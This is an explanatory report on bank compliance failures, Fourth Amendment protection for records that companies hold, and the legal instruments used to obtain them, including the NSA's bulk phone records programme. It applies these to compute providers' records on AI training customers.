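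Danske's branch in Estonia let customers who lived outside the country move large sums with very little oversight. To keep its correspondent accounts, Danske misrepresented its controls and its ability to monitor transactions, according to Orrick's *Danish financial institution fined $2 billion for anti-money-laundering compliance failures* (2022). The conduct lasted from 2008 to 2016. American banks processed $160 billion for the branch's Russian and other high-risk clients, according to eesti.ca's *Danske Bank pleads guilty to money-laundering in Estonia* (2022).

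Danske Bank knew about illicit transactions by February 2014 from internal audits, regulators and Howard Wilkinson, a whistleblower who ran its trading business in the Baltic countries. His warning reached people who could have acted on it, but the conduct prosecutors described continued for about two more years.

In December 2022 Danske pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit bank fraud, and a federal judge accepted the plea the following month. The Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks* puts the forfeiture at $2 billion, part of which covered payments to other authorities. According to Retail Banker International, $1.21 billion was for the Justice Department, $178.6 million for the US securities regulator and $678 million for Denmark. Danske's Estonian branch has closed.

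### How the failures came to light

| Firm | How long the failure lasted | What helped expose it | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of Boston | Four years | An investigation into organised crime | $500,000 |
| TD Bank | Nearly ten years | Criminal investigations of customers and staff | A little over $3 billion |
| Binance | About six years | A federal investigation | $3.4 billion to FinCEN |
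| Danske Bank | About eight years | Internal audits, a whistleblower and regulators | About $2 billion |

All four cases ended in guilty pleas, and failures that nobody has found are left out, so the cases can't show how common such failures are. But in the three recent cases, people inside the firm knew about the problem years before the government punished the firm. At TD, cashiers as well as managers knew about it.

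Regulators had seen parts of the problem at TD too. In 2013 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told the bank to develop procedures for updating its monitoring rules. In 2015 the regulator asked for closer monitoring of high-risk customers. For three years in a row the bank replied that the new rules were in development, but it never introduced them. An examiner who had tested a sample of payments instead of relying on progress reports might have found much sooner that the rules were missing.

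Missing suspicious activity reports are especially hard to detect. Cash leaves other traces, such as a bank's deposits at the Federal Reserve, and a transfer between two banks leaves a record at each. But if a bank never becomes suspicious, no second record shows that a report is missing. FinCEN's order describes a fraudulent property investment scheme that moved more than $300 million through TD from 2018 to 2023. The bank began reporting it only after a law enforcement inquiry in 2021, and its early reports covered about 1% of the suspicious activity.

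### Do fines deter?

TD had been penalized for a similar failure in 2013, when it paid $37.5 million for not reporting about $900 million in suspicious activity linked to a Florida lawyer's Ponzi scheme. The penalty equaled about six days' profit at the bank's 2023 rate, and TD did not effectively improve its monitoring afterwards.

Penalties against other banks didn't help much either. In February 2018 another American bank settled a case that arose partly because it had stopped testing whether its alert thresholds were missing suspicious payments. A senior TD compliance official assured colleagues that TD always compared its own programme with such cases. But by then it had effectively stopped the same kind of testing, and over the next five years it tested only one of its roughly 40 rules.

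The bank saved money every year, while the large penalty was uncertain and came a decade later. It acted much faster when the authorities were watching it closely, nearly doubling its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024. How soon a bank expects to be caught probably matters more than the size of the fine.

Fines can still encourage defensive filing. Filing another report on a customer who has already attracted attention costs a bank far less than monitoring billions of payments to find customers who haven't. A bank that fears punishment for individual missed reports may therefore file too many reports on some customers while hardly looking at others.

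### FinCEN's proposal to focus on serious failures

FinCEN's proposed rule of April 2026 on compliance programmes would focus enforcement on significant or systemic failures. It was still a proposal in June.

The argument for the change is that even a bank with a sound programme will make mistakes. A higher threshold for enforcement would give such a bank less reason to file reports defensively, leaving it more time for riskier customers. It would not have protected TD, which ignored most payments, or Binance, which never filed a report, because both failures were systemic on any reasonable reading.

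The main argument against requiring examiners to show that a failure is significant before they can act is that a systemic failure can look minor for years. At TD, examiners and auditors found an outdated list of high-risk countries, overdue reviews and delayed technology projects. Each might have seemed too small to justify a penalty, and the bank's assurances made the problems look temporary. The requirement would also give banks more reason to dispute examiners' findings and less reason to fix small problems early.

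Regulators could spare banks fines for isolated mistakes but still set deadlines for fixing them and check the results themselves. If they waited for proof of a systemic failure, they would probably keep learning about the worst cases from criminal investigators.

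## Does the Constitution protect records that a company holds?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Police generally need a warrant to go through the papers in someone's desk. To issue one, a judge or magistrate must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. If a company has the same information in its files, police can often get it with a subpoena, which doesn't require probable cause. This is because of the third-party doctrine, a rule from the 1970s under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a company.

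The Supreme Court has narrowed the doctrine twice since 2018, both times in cases about mobile phone location. It has never ruled on records of who rents computing power, so the extent of their constitutional protection has to be inferred from cases about banks, telephones and hotels.

### Bank records and dialled numbers

Soon after Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act, a bankers' association, a bank, several depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged it in court. They argued that when a bank copies its customers' cheques on the Treasury's orders, it acts as a government agent and so seizes the customers' records. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that keeping a record was not a search, because the government still needed existing legal process, such as a subpoena, to see it.

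The Court also upheld a rule, blocked by a lower court, that required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. It held that the rule did not violate the banks' rights, because a bank is a party to the transactions it reports and businesses have no unqualified right to keep their affairs secret. It did not decide whether the reports violated depositors' rights, since none of the depositors who sued had claimed to make cash transactions that large.

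Two years later, the Court considered a customer's rights in *United States v. Miller* (1976). Federal agents suspected Mitch Miller of running an illegal whiskey distillery in Georgia and subpoenaed two banks for his records. The banks complied without telling him. The Court held that Miller had no Fourth Amendment interest in the cheques and deposit slips because he had given the information to the banks voluntarily, their employees saw it in the ordinary course of business, and he had taken the risk that they would pass it on. According to the official summary of the ruling, reproduced by Tax Notes, the banks' legal duty to keep the records made no difference. A customer therefore can't defeat a subpoena just by showing that the government required the company to keep the records.

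*Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended the rule to telephones. After a robbery in Baltimore, the victim began to get calls from a man who said he was the robber. Without a warrant, police asked the telephone company to record the numbers a suspect dialled from home, and the record showed a call to the victim. The Court held that the police hadn't needed a warrant. Official conduct counts as a search if it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable, and the Court thought callers could not expect privacy in numbers they knowingly gave to the telephone company.

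### Where a phone has been

A mobile phone regularly connects to nearby masts, and the carrier records each connection. Police investigating a series of robberies at Radio Shack shops obtained these records for a suspect, Timothy Carpenter, without a warrant. The records showed his location an average of 101 times a day, each time to within an area of one-eighth to four square miles.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), five of the nine justices held that obtaining seven days of a phone's location records was a search. They distinguished these records from bank records for two reasons. Location records can show visits to a doctor, a political office or a private home, so they reveal far more about a person's life. And people don't share them in any ordinary sense, because the phone creates them automatically and few people can manage without a phone. The Court called its decision narrow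 (quoted in Solove, 2026, *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*). It left *Smith* and *Miller* in place and did not consider collection methods involving foreign affairs or national security.

*Chatrie v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided on 29 June 2026, began with another robbery. In 2019 a man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police had no suspect, but the robber had appeared to be talking on a mobile phone, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on every phone inside a boundary drawn around a crime scene. At the time, Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery. It then gave them two hours of movements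 for nine of those users, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

The Court held by six votes to three that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected the government's argument that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. She wrote that if the Fourth Amendment covers a kind of information, it applies no matter how much the police obtain. The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on. Kagan replied that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires them to opt in to something.

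Her opinion also compared Location History to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them, because users consulted and edited it much as they would a diary. That argument could apply well beyond location data. Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result through property law. He would abandon both the third-party doctrine and the test of reasonable expectations of privacy, and ask whether the data were among Chatrie's "papers" or "effects". He thought the data were Chatrie's effects, partly because Google's terms called them the user's information and let the user edit, export or delete them.

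The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. It sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which must decide whether each of the three steps had probable cause and was specific enough. That court can also reconsider whether prosecutors may use the evidence even if the warrant was invalid, because the police relied on it in good faith. Chatrie's conviction could therefore stand even if he wins the argument about searches.

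By then, Google had changed the service. Since July 2025, it has stored Location History on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. A company required by law to keep records couldn't make that change.

### How far *Chatrie* reaches

In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito warned that the majority had given no way to tell which records now need a warrant. He asked about a person's Amazon purchases, Google searches and payments on Venmo, a service for sending money by phone. He thought the third-party doctrine still covered all of these, but feared that the warrant requirement would eventually spread to every form of digital surveillance. He also pointed out that card payments can reveal as much about someone as their movements, and that a bank card is about as hard to live without as a phone. The majority doesn't answer this comparison very well,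 but someone who accepts it could conclude that *Miller* was wrong instead of agreeing with Alito.

Lawyers disagree about what *Chatrie* will change. Solove, a law professor, thinks it dramatically curtails the third-party doctrine and will force a rethink of many kinds of government data gathering. Lopez (2026), in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, warns that without new legislation the ruling could be the high point of digital privacy. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), a law firm's guide to the decision, takes the middle view that *Smith* and *Miller* are still good law, but that courts are more likely to protect material that users treat as their own or that reveals their personal activities.

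The lower courts have had only five months to work this out, and for now the more useful rulings on other kinds of record are older. According to Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected records of their Google searches. That ruling looks vulnerable now, because searches can be very revealing and users can view and delete their own history. It is harder to argue that the Constitution protects financial records, as a long dispute over cryptocurrency accounts shows.

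### The Coinbase summons

In 2016 the IRS served a "John Doe" summons on Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The IRS uses this kind of summons to get records on taxpayers whose names it doesn't know, and a court must approve it first. The IRS asked for the records of every American customer who had made a transaction between 2013 and 2015. Coinbase refused, and the IRS narrowed its demand to customers who had bought, sold, sent or received at least $20,000 in a year, which left 14,355 accounts. A judge then ordered Coinbase to hand over names, addresses, tax numbers and transaction records, but not its correspondence with customers or the files from its identity checks.

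One of the accounts had belonged to James Harper. In 2019 he learned that the IRS had his records when it wrote to him that he might not have reported his transactions properly. He maintained that he had reported them properly, and sued to make the IRS return or destroy the records. In *Harper v. Werfel*, Judge Lipez (2024) wrote for the First Circuit appeals court that the records were directly comparable to the cheques and deposit slips in *Miller*. He reasoned that even several years of transactions gave a much less detailed picture of a person's life than phone location data did, that nobody needs a cryptocurrency account, and that each transaction takes a deliberate act by the customer.

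Harper relied on a 2010 ruling that protected emails stored with an internet provider. But an email provider only carries messages between other people, whereas Coinbase's records were about its own dealings with its customers. Coinbase's terms of service also did little to help Harper. Coinbase promised reasonable precautions against disclosure, but the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire noted that it also warned customers it might share their information in response to a subpoena. Harper also complained that the IRS had given him no notice or chance to respond. The appeals court rejected this because he had no protected interest in the records, according to ABA Banking Journal.

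Harper appealed to the Supreme Court, where the case became *Harper v. Faulkender* after the IRS changed leadership. Several states and policy groups supported him, according to Shaw's *States, Policy Orgs Support Crypto Trader in Fourth Amendment Claim Against IRS*. Harper regarded the data as his private financial information, while the government's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Haungs and colleagues, 2025) described it as records that the exchange had created and maintained. The justices declined to hear the case on 30 June 2025 and gave no reason, according to InvestmentNews' *Supreme Court slaps down challenge to IRS summons for Coinbase user data* (2025). Their refusal left the First Circuit's ruling in place without endorsing it.

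A year later, *Chatrie* weakened one part of that ruling. The First Circuit had reasoned that customers choose to make each transaction, and in *Chatrie* the government lost with a similar argument that users choose to turn on Location History. But the *Chatrie* majority also repeated the Court's earlier view that there is "a world of difference" between location data and bank records, so Harper would probably lose again on the same facts.

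### What the company can object to

Even if a customer has no constitutional right to stop a disclosure, the company may have one of its own. Los Angeles used to require hotels to record their guests' details, keep the register for 90 days and show it to any police officer who asked. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), five justices held that the inspection rule violated the Fourth Amendment because a hotel could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before being punished for refusing.

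The ruling was modest. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the register, and the police still didn't need a warrant. They could use an administrative subpoena, which an agency issues without a judge, as long as the hotel had a chance to contest it. The ruling did not give the guests any rights. The Court also kept an exception for closely regulated industries, where inspectors may not have to give businesses that chance. It had recognised only four such industries (alcohol, firearms, mining and car scrapyards) and refused to add hotels. A compute provider, a firm that rents out the chips and data centres on which AI models are trained and run, would probably fall outside the exception today, though a strict licensing system for such firms could bring them within it.

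A company that objects can greatly reduce how much data the government gets. Coinbase's resistance helped reduce a demand for records on all its American customers to one covering 14,355 accounts. In *Chatrie*, the police first asked for further data on all 19 phones, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted that they settled for nine only because Google insisted. But customers have no control over whether a company objects, and Miller's banks handed over his records without objecting.

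### Sorting compute records

A compute provider holds everything from ordinary invoices to its customers' most valuable files. Based on the cases so far, the table shows how a court would probably treat a customer's objection to an official demand for each kind of record.

| Record | Closest comparison | Customer's likely protection |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and payment details | Coinbase's account records | Weak |
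| Bills and chip-hours | Bank statements in *Miller* | Weak |
| Detailed usage patterns | Between dialled numbers and phone location | Uncertain, and weaker for companies |
| Stored code and model weights | Emails and documents in *Chatrie* | Strong |

The provider needs to know who its customers are and how much they owe. If a company rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, the provider bills it for 21.6 million chip-hours. An official could use that figure to roughly estimate the size of a training run, and the customer may consider it a commercial secret. But the provider produced the figure for its own business, as a bank produces a statement, and *Miller* applies even if the customer expected the information to stay confidential.

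Usage patterns are harder to classify. A provider may log how busy each chip is and how much data passes between chips, which could reveal when a customer starts a large training run or changes its methods. Like a carrier's mast records, these logs are a by-product of the service, and the customer may never see them, so the customer less clearly chose to share them. But *Carpenter* protected mast records mainly because they reveal so much about a person's private life, which a company's training schedule doesn't. Someone who rents a few chips for a personal project would have a better argument for protection, especially if the logs showed what the project was about.

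Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. A customer's weights and code are its own work, and it can normally change or delete them. The provider stores them but doesn't need to read them to bill the customer. They therefore fit Kagan's comparison with documents on Google's servers. Perhaps they fit Gorsuch's property test even better, since a 2016 law review article he quotes on the original meaning of "effects" counts "commercial items and goods" as effects. WilmerHale notes that a federal statute already requires a warrant for stored content.

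The government probably couldn't avoid this by asking the provider to examine the files and report only a conclusion, such as what a model was trained to do. Alito made a similar argument in *Chatrie*, where Google had sent the police a spreadsheet of facts drawn from its files instead of the files themselves, but the majority still found a search. Gorsuch wrote that the government conducts a search when it makes a company look through someone's data. This problem applies to any report that requires opening a customer's files, but not to a chip-hour total from the provider's own billing system.

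Most customers who rent chips at very large scale are companies, which weakens their position somewhat. The Fourth Amendment protects companies from unreasonable searches, but *Shultz* confirmed that they can't invoke the privilege against self-incrimination and have no general right to secrecy. Much of the reasoning in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* is about family, religion, politics and health, which have little to do with a corporate account. A company's best argument is that it owns the files, which helps with model weights much more than with bills. The provider can separately object to a demand for any of these records, for example because it is too broad, even if the customer has no right to object.

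### When the law requires a report on every customer

Most of these cases began with a crime or a suspected offence. A central database of compute records would instead depend on a rule requiring providers to report every customer who meets some condition, and the Supreme Court has said much less about such rules.

*Shultz* is the closest precedent, but it didn't decide the customers' objections. Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun, whose votes were needed for the six-justice majority's ruling, added that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial transactions can reveal a person's associations and beliefs. In a footnote in *Miller*, the Court stressed that it was dealing with narrowly directed subpoenas and not a wide-ranging inquiry at officials' own discretion. Harper asked the justices to confine the third-party doctrine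 to targeted surveillance, but they didn't take his case. The Court therefore hasn't settled whether the argument that customers take a risk when they deal with a bank also justifies collecting records on all of them.

A narrow rule requiring reports on compute purchases would probably survive a constitutional challenge. Banks have filed reports on large cash transactions for more than 50 years, and a duty to report very large purchases of computing power would cover far fewer customers, most of them companies. *Shultz* also upheld reports on large movements of money across the border, partly because Congress has broad power over foreign commerce. That power would help justify a rule about foreign customers. A duty to report every student who rents a chip for an afternoon would be harder to defend. Providers could also challenge a rule on other grounds. The San Diego shop won its injunction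 because of the way FinCEN had made the $200 order.

If the government required routine reporting of records that the Fourth Amendment protects, each transfer would be a search, and the government can't show probable cause about customers whom nobody suspects. It would have to rely on an exception, such as the one for some regulatory inspections, where courts have accepted reasonable general standards in place of individual suspicion. A central database of customers' code or weights is therefore probably unconstitutional, though a database of chip-hours is probably allowed. If providers keep the code and weights themselves, the government can still get a warrant for a particular customer's files.

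These cases all concern the transfer of records from a company to the government, and none decides whether an official needs permission to search records the government already holds. Under *Patel*, a provider that keeps its own records should be able to contest each new demand, but it has no similar opportunity when an agency searches a central database. Kagan, writing about location data that Google held, said that picking out a few hours from an all-encompassing database doesn't make the intrusion smaller. A customer might try to extend that argument to the government's own files, but for chip-hours and customer names, any limit on later searches would probably have to come from Congress.

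## What can force a company to hand over its records?

The Constitution does not protect most company-held records from the government, so customers are protected mainly by statutes that set conditions for obtaining the records. These conditions vary with the legal instrument an agency uses, from an official's signature to a judge's finding that the agency already has good evidence.

### From subpoena to search warrant

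An administrative subpoena is the easiest to obtain, because the agency signs it itself, under a power from Congress. If the company refuses, the agency must drop the demand or ask a court to enforce it, according to IBTimes UK's *DHS Sends Subpoenas to Google, Meta, Reddit, and Discord to Identify Americans*. Courts usually enforce a subpoena that falls within the agency's powers, covers relevant records and isn't too burdensome.

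A federal grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges, can also demand records with a subpoena. In practice, a prosecutor fills in a form that the court clerk has already signed, and no judge has to approve it. A company can ask a judge to cancel the subpoena. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* (2015) explains that a company can win an argument about relevance only if there is no reasonable possibility that the records will help the investigation. The FBI can also demand certain customer records in terrorism and espionage investigations by issuing a national security letter, which doesn't need a judge's approval.

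A judge must approve an order under section 2703(d) of the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that limits what telephone, email and cloud companies may tell the government about their customers. The investigator must give specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. This standard requires more than an official's word but less than the probable cause needed for a search warrant.

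Business-records orders come from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which usually hears only the government's side. The National Security Agency once used them to collect telephone records in bulk. Until March 2020 the orders could cover any document or object relevant to a national security investigation, but that version of the law has expired for most newer cases. The version now in force applies only to airlines and other carriers, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The government reported three orders for 2025, all under the expired version, which still applies to older cases. They produced an estimated 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers, a count that is so large because it includes identifiers in contact with a target.

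| Instrument | Who signs | What the government must show | Records it reaches | Is the customer told? | How the company can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative subpoena | An agency official | Nothing in advance | Whatever the agency's statute covers | Usually up to the company | Refuse, and argue its case if the agency goes to court |
| Grand jury subpoena | The court clerk, before a prosecutor fills it in | Nothing in advance | Most business records, but only basic details of phone and cloud customers | Up to the company, unless a law or judge forbids it | Ask a judge to cancel or narrow it |
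| National security letter | A senior FBI official | A written statement that the records are relevant | Phone and internet account details, bank records, credit reports | Usually not, because of a disclosure ban | Ask a court to set aside the letter or the ban |
| Section 2703(d) order | A judge | Specific facts showing relevance to a criminal investigation | Logs and other records about phone, email and cloud customers | Up to the company, unless a judge forbids it | Ask the judge to cancel it as too large or burdensome |
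| Business-records order (current version) | A judge of the surveillance court | Specific facts suggesting that the person is a foreign power or its agent | Records of carriers, hotels, storage and vehicle rental firms | No | The law sets out no procedure |
| Search warrant | A judge or magistrate | Probable cause | Almost anything, including stored files | Up to the company, unless a judge forbids it | Ask the judge to cancel or narrow it |

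### Congress's answer to *Miller*

In *Miller*, the Supreme Court let investigators use a man's bank records even though nobody had told him about the subpoenas. Congress responded with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. A federal agency that wants a customer's bank records must now usually send the customer a copy of the demand first. The customer then has 10 days, or 14 if the notice was mailed, to ask a court to block the demand.

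The Act has broad exceptions. It exempts grand jury subpoenas, which investigators used to get Mitch Miller's records, so it wouldn't have helped him. The notice rule also doesn't apply to the reports that banks file under the Bank Secrecy Act. If waiting could lead to an injury, serious damage to property or a suspect's escape, the agency can take the records first and file a sworn statement with a court within five days. The Act binds only federal agencies, and it protects only individuals and partnerships of up to five people, so it wouldn't cover even the bank records of most large customers of a compute provider.

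Another exception, for foreign intelligence, at first only allowed banks to cooperate with the FBI, and some refused, particularly in states with their own privacy laws. In 1986 Congress required banks to comply and gave the FBI a similar power over telephone companies, which created the first national security letters.

### How the FBI uses national security letters

Congress extended the letters to credit agencies in the 1990s and made them much easier to issue in 2001. Before 2001, the records had to concern a foreign power or its agent, and a senior official at headquarters had to sign. The USA PATRIOT Act required only that the records be relevant to an investigation of terrorism or foreign spying, and it let the heads of the FBI's 56 field offices sign. The FBI can therefore demand records on people it doesn't suspect, such as anyone who has phoned a suspect. It may not investigate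 an American solely for speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects.

A national security letter can't get the contents of a call or an email, but it can reveal who knows whom and who pays whom. In one case, the FBI used letters to get the bank records of convenience store owners it suspected of sending money to al-Qaeda affiliates. The records showed that the owners had sent millions of dollars to two people. The FBI's *Response to DOJ Inspector General's Report* (2007) called the letters indispensable, partly because they also help agents clear people and close cases.

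One national security letter can contain several requests, for example one for each of seven telephone numbers. The FBI made about 8,500 requests in 2000, 39,000 in 2003, 56,000 in 2004 and 47,000 in 2005, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2007). Nine letters in one investigation, covering 11,100 telephone numbers, account for much of the 2004 peak. The real totals were higher, because the FBI's database left out an estimated 6% of the requests.

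The numbers are now lower. From 2022 to 2024 the FBI issued about 11,000 letters a year, containing between 32,617 and 37,267 requests annually, according to ODNI's previous *Annual Statistical Transparency Report*. In 2025 it issued 8,865 letters, or about 24 a day, containing 29,203 requests.

### The disclosure ban

A company that receives a national security letter usually may not tell the customer. For years this ban was automatic and permanent, and it was unclear whether the company could consult a lawyer. After two courts found constitutional problems with these rules, Congress amended the law in 2006 to let companies consult a lawyer and challenge both the letter and the ban. But if a senior official certified that disclosure would do harm, a judge had to accept the certification unless the official had acted in bad faith. A federal appeals court rejected that rule and held that the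 government must show a good reason for secrecy.

Since the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, if a company objects to a ban, the government has had to go to court and give specific facts showing a risk, for example to national security, an investigation or someone's safety. The Act also requires each letter to identify a particular person, account or similar target, so the FBI can't use one to demand records on all of a company's customers. Companies may publish roughly how many letters they receive, in formats the law prescribes. Someone who knowingly breaks a ban to obstruct an investigation can go to prison for up to five years.

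These reforms help a company that is willing to challenge a letter, but they do much less for the customer, because she can't challenge a letter she doesn't know about.

### What the inspector general found

For the 2007 review, inspectors read 77 case files and 293 letters at four field offices. In 17 of the files, or 22%, they found at least one possible violation that the FBI had not reported. They counted 22 violations in this small sample, nearly as many as the 26 that the whole FBI had reported over the same three years. They found no intentional violations. Ten came from companies mistakenly sending records that the FBI hadn't asked for.

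In a more serious case, a unit at FBI headquarters sent three telephone companies at least 739 "exigent letters" between March 2003 and December 2005, asking for records on about 3,000 telephone numbers. The unit claimed in the letters that there was an emergency and that the FBI had already asked prosecutors for subpoenas. In many cases there was no emergency, and officials admitted that they hadn't submitted the subpoena requests beforehand. The staff who signed the letters had no authority to issue national security letters, but the companies supplied the records anyway.

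According to the Congressional Research Service, a further review in 2010 showed how this had become routine. The telephone companies had stationed employees in FBI offices, where they sometimes drafted the exigent letters for agents to sign. They also let agents look at records on their screens without paperwork. One senior official compared it to "having the ATM in your living room". The companies still held the records, but they had stopped checking whether the FBI was entitled to them. The FBI later ended the practice, and the inspector general judged that it had taken appropriate action.

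After the 2005 London bombings, the FBI sent a university in North Carolina a letter demanding a student's records, including health records. The university refused because the letter asked for more than the law allowed. The refusal made the FBI use a lawful instrument, a grand jury subpoena, to get the records.

Records that the FBI gets through national security letters can also build up into a central database. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI copied much of the data into its own systems, one of which nearly 12,000 people could search. The data in those systems did not have to be labeled as coming from a national security letter.

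In 2013 the President's Review Group, which had opposed the central store of phone records, recommended that a judge approve each national security letter except in emergencies. It saw no principled reason to let FBI officials issue these demands when judges had to approve business-records orders. But it conceded that the surveillance court could not then handle 60 letters a day. Congress did not adopt the proposal. At about 24 letters a day, the workload objection is now weaker, although the court would still need more judges or staff.

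### One cloud customer and three demands

Suppose federal agents suspect that a foreign company under American sanctions is secretly renting chips from a cloud provider. They have only an account number, and they want to know who controls the account, what the customer has been doing, and what is in its files.

Under the Stored Communications Act, the agents can use an administrative or grand jury subpoena to get the customer's name and address, how long it has had the account, when and from which network addresses it logged in, and the card or bank account it pays with. They don't have to tell the customer. They use these details to trace the account to a small trading firm that has no obvious use for 4,000 chips and a bank account that the sanctioned company has funded.

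A subpoena won't get detailed logs of how the customer used the chips, so the agents apply for a section 2703(d) order, citing the payments as the specific facts it requires. The provider then sends logs showing that the chips ran almost continuously for two months and that someone controlled them from the sanctioned company's offices. With that evidence, the agents can likely show probable cause and get a warrant for the stored code and model weights.

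The statute itself protects files less than this example suggests. Under the U.S. Code section *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, the government always needs a warrant for the contents of messages that a communications provider has stored for 180 days or less. It can sometimes get older messages without one, according to PolicyRisk's *Required Disclosure of Customer Communications or Records* (2026), and the same looser rules can apply to files in cloud storage. After *Chatrie*, though, agents who relied on those rules would risk having a court exclude the evidence.

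The Act covers companies that offer storage or processing to the public. A provider that builds a data centre for a single customer might fall outside it, and a subpoena might then be enough to get the logs. More importantly for regulators, a 2703(d) order requires a criminal investigation, so an official who only wants to know who is training large AI models can't use one. A national security letter might not work either, because the relevant law covers communications providers, and a firm that only rents out chips may not be one.

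### Demands that no judge sees

Since early 2025, the Department of Homeland Security has used administrative subpoenas under a section of the Tariff Act of 1930 to demand that companies identify people who criticise or monitor immigration enforcement online, according to a lawsuit by the EFF, a digital rights group. Congress wrote that section to help customs officials work out the duties on imported goods. By February 2026, the department had sent technology companies hundreds of administrative subpoenas within a few months, according to the Military.com article *DHS Collecting Big Tech Users' Personal Data, Issuing Subpoenas For ICE-Related Criticism* (2026).

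*A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies* (Trujillo, 2026) collects the cases that had become public. The department withdrew its demands in nine of the 15 entries on the EFF list, mostly after a user sued or the company objected. In three, the company handed over the data. T-Mobile handed over data on a journalist and others on the day of the demand.

Companies and users who resist therefore often win, but the list probably exaggerates how often. A demand usually becomes public only if the company tells the user or publishes a report, and outsiders don't know what happened to most of the others. Companies often, but not always, tell users about these subpoenas, according to the ACLU's *When the Government Demands Info About Your Online Accounts* (2026). In one case, the department asked Reddit to keep a summons secret but did not require it to. The user went to court and the department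 withdrew the summons, according to the Civil Liberties Defense Center's *DHS Withdraws Summons in Resounding Win for First Amendment Rights* (2026).

An agency that loses one legal tool can also try another. In two of the listed cases, the department withdrew its subpoena and a grand jury subpoena replaced it. ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026) reports that the ACLU is now suing over dozens of grand jury subpoenas that it says are meant to identify the government's critics. A judge will hear arguments on 6 January 2027. The government has not yet answered the claims in court, and it may have had better reasons in some cases than in others. For example, one user had posted address information about an immigration officer.

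Even when an agency can demand records without a judge's approval, keeping them with companies limits how many people it can look into, because it has to ask about particular accounts and each request leaves a record outside the government. The protection for any one customer is much weaker, because it depends on the company being free to tell her about the demand and willing to spend money on her behalf. Under current law, a cloud customer's name and payment details usually have only this weaker protection.

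## What happened when US phone records moved from the government to the carriers?

The United States has tried both arrangements on the same kind of data. From late 2001 until 2015, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected Americans' call detail records in a central database. These show which numbers a call connected, when it took place and how long it lasted, but not what anyone said. Congress then left the records with the telephone companies, or carriers, and let the agency request only those within two steps of a suspect's number. The agency abandoned this second programme after about three years.

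### The central database

The NSA began collecting phone records in bulk soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, under presidential orders that each lasted 30 to 45 days. From May 2006 it instead used orders of about 90 days from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, issued under section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the business-records power that Congress had widened after the attacks. By late 2013, fifteen judges had issued such orders in 36 decisions, according to the President's Review Group (Clarke and colleagues).

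An order required a carrier to send the agency new records of both local and international calls every day. The records included codes that identify a handset or a subscriber's account, but no names, addresses or locations. The agency kept them for five years.

The main safeguard was that an analyst could search only with a starting number and specific facts that gave reason to suspect the number was linked to a particular foreign terrorist group. Only 22 people at the agency could approve a starting number. The court set the standard but did not review individual searches, before or afterwards.

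Each search then spread from the starting number to its contacts, and from those to their contacts. Clarke and colleagues give an example in which every number has been in contact with 100 others over five years. The first step returns 100 numbers, and the second returns 100 × 100, or 10,000. In a few cases the agency took a third step, which would return a million. In 2012 it searched from 288 starting numbers, and those searches led to 12 tips to the FBI. On the same assumption of 100 contacts per number, two steps from each starting number would have returned up to 2.9 million numbers in total.

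The results went into a second database with weaker rules. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, described this database in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). According to the report, analysts could search it for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, without suspecting a particular number. The board noted that the database held millions of records, mostly about Americans whom nobody suspected of anything.

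The safeguard on the main database also failed for years. In early 2009 the court learned that the agency had been checking all incoming records against an alert list for two and a half years, and that nearly 90% of the numbers on it did not meet the standard. Analysts had also searched from 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers because they did not realise they were searching this database. Judge Reggie Walton found the violations unintentional, but the NSA's director conceded that no single person had fully understood how the system worked. For about six months, the agency needed the court's approval for each search.

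### Why two reviews opposed it

The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when the Guardian reported on documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. The surveillance court had first approved the programme seven years earlier, but no judge of the court wrote an opinion explaining why it was lawful until that August.

The government's case was based on speed and completeness. If a terrorist abroad had been calling someone in the United States, an analyst could find the contact in one search, and then find that person's contacts across all participating carriers. Officials also valued searches that found nothing, because these suggested that a foreign plot had no American side and let investigators work on something else.

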